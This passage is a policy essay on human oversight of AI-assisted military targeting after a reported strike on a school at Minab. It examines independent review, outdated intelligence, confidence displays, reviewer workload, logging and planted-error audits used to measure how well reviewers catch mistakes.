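In an independent review, a second person checks the target against material that neither the first person nor the software used, which helps meet the condition of information. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years, partly by relying on several intelligence sources.

More reviewers don't help much if they all read the same file. Suppose 30 per cent of wrong records can't be recognised from the file because every picture in it is old. Ten reviewers with that file will catch at most 70 per cent of the wrong records, while one reviewer who opens a recent picture might catch the rest. At Minab, separate sources existed. The school had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Defense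 One argues that Centcom moved too fast to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's data against that of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery.

A full second review roughly doubles the work. A headquarters could save staff time by reserving it for targets near civilians and a random sample of the others, provided the reviewer can stop a strike and doesn't work for the person asking for more targets.

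An easier measure is to show how old each piece of information is, but the people in charge have to act on it. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's software for developing targets already carried warnings that Iranian records needed rechecking. Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites, such as the school that was hit, largely unverified. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that two of the sources said commanders went ahead with the strike for "expediency".

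This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, unless the warnings appeared in a different program from the one those staff were using. If CNN's sources are right, the date alone wasn't enough. A stricter design would hold back any record older than, say, a year until an analyst attached a newer picture or a named commander overrode the block in writing. The system would then block old records by default, without a junior analyst having to argue with a commander.

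Showing how uncertain the software is may do even less. In the meal experiment, some participants also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure, which made no significant difference. The radiologists' screen suggests one reason. It showed the AI's confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside anything rated 60 per cent or higher. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings rated between 60 and 65, but only 20 per cent of those rated between 55 and 59. The ratings were close, so the triangle probably influenced the radiologists more than the number did. An officer could likewise be influenced more by a red "launcher" label on the lorry than by the "61%" beside it.

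### Explanations and training

Explanations are meant to serve the condition of understanding. But in the meal experiment, everyone who received advice also received an explanation, and most of those who saw the advice immediately still followed it when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* summarises five other studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Whether explanations make checking easier may matter more than their effect on trust, which the experiments with Israeli personnel mainly compared.

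An explanation that points to two long tubes in one frame of the video lets the officer check in seconds whether they look like launch rails. If it lists forty characteristics and their weights, she would probably find it quicker to study the lorry herself, and under pressure she may check neither the list nor the lorry.

Training can teach an officer where the software is weak, for example at dusk. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An officer who knows this won't assume a wood is empty because the screen shows no targets. Governments also promise training more readily than any other measure, since it doesn't slow down any particular strike.

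However, this training takes a lot of staff time at scale. A Pentagon official says more than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and training 100,000 people for one day takes about 450 working years. The benefit is also uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing doctors to think at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching them about bias beforehand. No public experiment seems to show whether teaching targeting staff about a system's known failures helps them catch more of those failures.

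### How many targets can one reviewer check?

A limit on targets per reviewer preserves time for each decision. It also makes it easier to refuse further targets, because a reviewer who has reached the limit can cite a rule instead of defying a superior. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be the time available if one person handled every target in turn. A staff of 20 sharing the work would have much longer for each target, so the limit has to be set per person.

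A headquarters could limit how many targets each reviewer checks, based on how long a proper check takes. The veterinary radiologists said that complex cases take them 10 to 20 minutes in their normal work. If a difficult target takes 10 minutes and a reviewer can concentrate on checking for six hours of a shift, that reviewer can check at most 36 targets per shift. Checking 1,000 such targets in a day would require 28 reviewers. These numbers are only an illustration, because there seems to be no public research on how many targets a person can check before they start to miss more mistakes.

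Commanders could raise the limit when they want more targets, much as Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold. An army could make this harder by deciding before a war who may raise the limit and requiring them to record why.

### Is anyone really checking?

To find out whether these measures work, an army needs logs. A log that records only that a named officer approved the strike at 14:02 helps assign blame but is of little other use. A better one would record what information was on her screen, how old it was, what she opened, how long she looked, and whether anyone objected. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, recorded each person's first judgment, the advice and the final decision, and compared the three to measure how far people relied on the AI.

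Software can record most of this automatically, so it takes little time, though storing and protecting secret logs costs money. The logs help investigators discover which of the five conditions were missing, so that the army can correct the problem, but they don't directly meet any of the conditions for the officer making today's decision. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators can't learn from a machine's recommendation in this way if nobody can follow how the machine reached it.

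Keeping a log doesn't by itself make anyone think. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors, points out that their logs were for documentation, not reflection. Officers who know that the software records which files they open may open files without reading them.

Logs also record how many recommendations the reviewers reject, but a low rejection rate is ambiguous. If reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 targets, they may have caught all 20 bad targets, or there may have been 100 bad targets and they missed 80.

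Planting known errors separates these cases. Airports add fake images of guns or bombs to X-rays of real bags, then check whether the screener notices. A targeting headquarters could insert records that an auditor knows to be wrong, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. The auditor would need a reliable way to remove every planted record before it could lead to a strike.

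*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a similar test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience helped but was far from enough. In ordinary use, the rate at which readers reject suggestions wouldn't reveal this problem, because nobody would know which suggestions were wrong.

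A small test can give a misleading catch rate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their measured rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). A larger test narrows the range, as the table shows. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the same reviewers have also rejected 30 real targets, all rightly. Dividing 30 by the catch rate estimates how many real targets were wrong, and subtracting 30 from that estimate gives the number the reviewers missed.

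| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible catch rate | Wrong targets that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% | about 8 to 47 |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | about 13 to 30 |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | about 16 to 25 |

At five minutes each, 400 planted records take about 33 hours of reviewers' time. A headquarters can spare that over several months, but testing each reviewer separately would take too much time. If one record in 50 is planted, the reviewers also have to check 20,000 records before the test is complete.

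If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the headquarters will overrate its reviewers. Some of the planted errors should be outdated records that the software doesn't flag, because reviewers get no prompt to recheck those. The auditor also has to include targets known to be good, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The test could also improve the checking, because reviewers who know that some records are false have a reason to keep looking.

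### Choices made over a system's whole life

Many mistakes are easier to prevent before an officer sees a target. For the lorry detector, engineers could add pictures of farm vehicles at dusk to the training data. Testers could measure its errors among barns as well as in open desert, and repeat the test after each update. The army could then switch the detector off in conditions where it had failed. Testing also helps officers understand the system, because they can judge when to trust it only if somebody has measured where it fails. This work takes testers and time before a system enters service, but it doesn't slow down a strike.

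Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that accountability should begin with the choice of training data and continue through reviews after each strike, with records that independent reviewers can use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the Pentagon's AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at the major commands, which would put testers near the people who notice failures. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule could stop other headquarters from repeating a mistake while its cause is still being investigated.

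After the Minab strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Besides flagging inconsistencies in the intelligence, Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom also uses more public information and has strengthened its reviews of planned targets. But Maven still can't correct the official databases. If it flags a school and nobody corrects the official entry, the warning may not reach someone using another program, just as the analyst's note about Minab never reached the target list.

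Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir seems to have published how many outdated records the new checks find or how many false alarms they raise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are out of date, and the software flags 90 of them but also 5 per cent of the current ones. Then 495 of its 585 flags would be false, and staff might start dismissing the flags, which doctors call alert fatigue. If the software raised few false alarms, staff might stop looking for themselves and miss the ten outdated records it didn't flag. The Pentagon could measure both effects by planting outdated records and comparing reviewers who have the new checks with reviewers who don't.

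### What if the enemy doesn't check?

A commander could object that all this takes time, and that an enemy who skips it will strike first. Suppose preparing a target by hand takes an hour and checking it takes ten minutes, and software cuts the preparation to five minutes. An army that keeps the check now needs 15 minutes per target instead of 70. An enemy with the same software and no check needs five, so the same number of staff can process three times as many targets.

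As with the opening attack on Iran, the objection that checking takes too long is strong for a mobile launcher but weak for a building that has been on file for years. An army can also add reviewers to check many buildings at once, so the checks require staff more than time.

Striking the wrong targets also wastes weapons. If an army has 100 missiles and one proposed target in ten is wrong, it will waste about ten missiles. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the mistakes cut this to about four. An army that runs short of missiles before it runs short of targets may therefore do more damage to the enemy by checking targets, even though it processes fewer of them.

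Mistakes also do political damage. Within two weeks of the Minab strike, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon asking for answers. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that restraint holds Western alliances together and sustains voters' support for a war. It notes that in British targeting, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. For instance, a lawful strike on an enemy commander might wreck secret ceasefire talks he is taking part in. The argument is plausible, though the effect is hard to measure, and a government that doesn't depend on allies or voters may suffer much less from its mistakes.

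The same commentary accepts that armies can't keep their present form of oversight at this speed. It proposes using AI for the checking, for example a second system that generates objections to each recommendation. This could help if the second system uses different data. However, the commentary gives no test results and concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

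Advocates of faster targeting also lack good evidence that the software makes strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

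The best reply to the objection is that software can save people time on routine work, such as copying coordinates and formatting orders, and they can spend that time on judgment. In the example above, the software saves 55 minutes per target, and a thorough check takes only ten. But a commander decides how to use the time saved, and can use all of it to strike more targets. If CNN's sources are right, American commanders at the start of the Iran war wouldn't wait even for the checks their own software prompted them to make.
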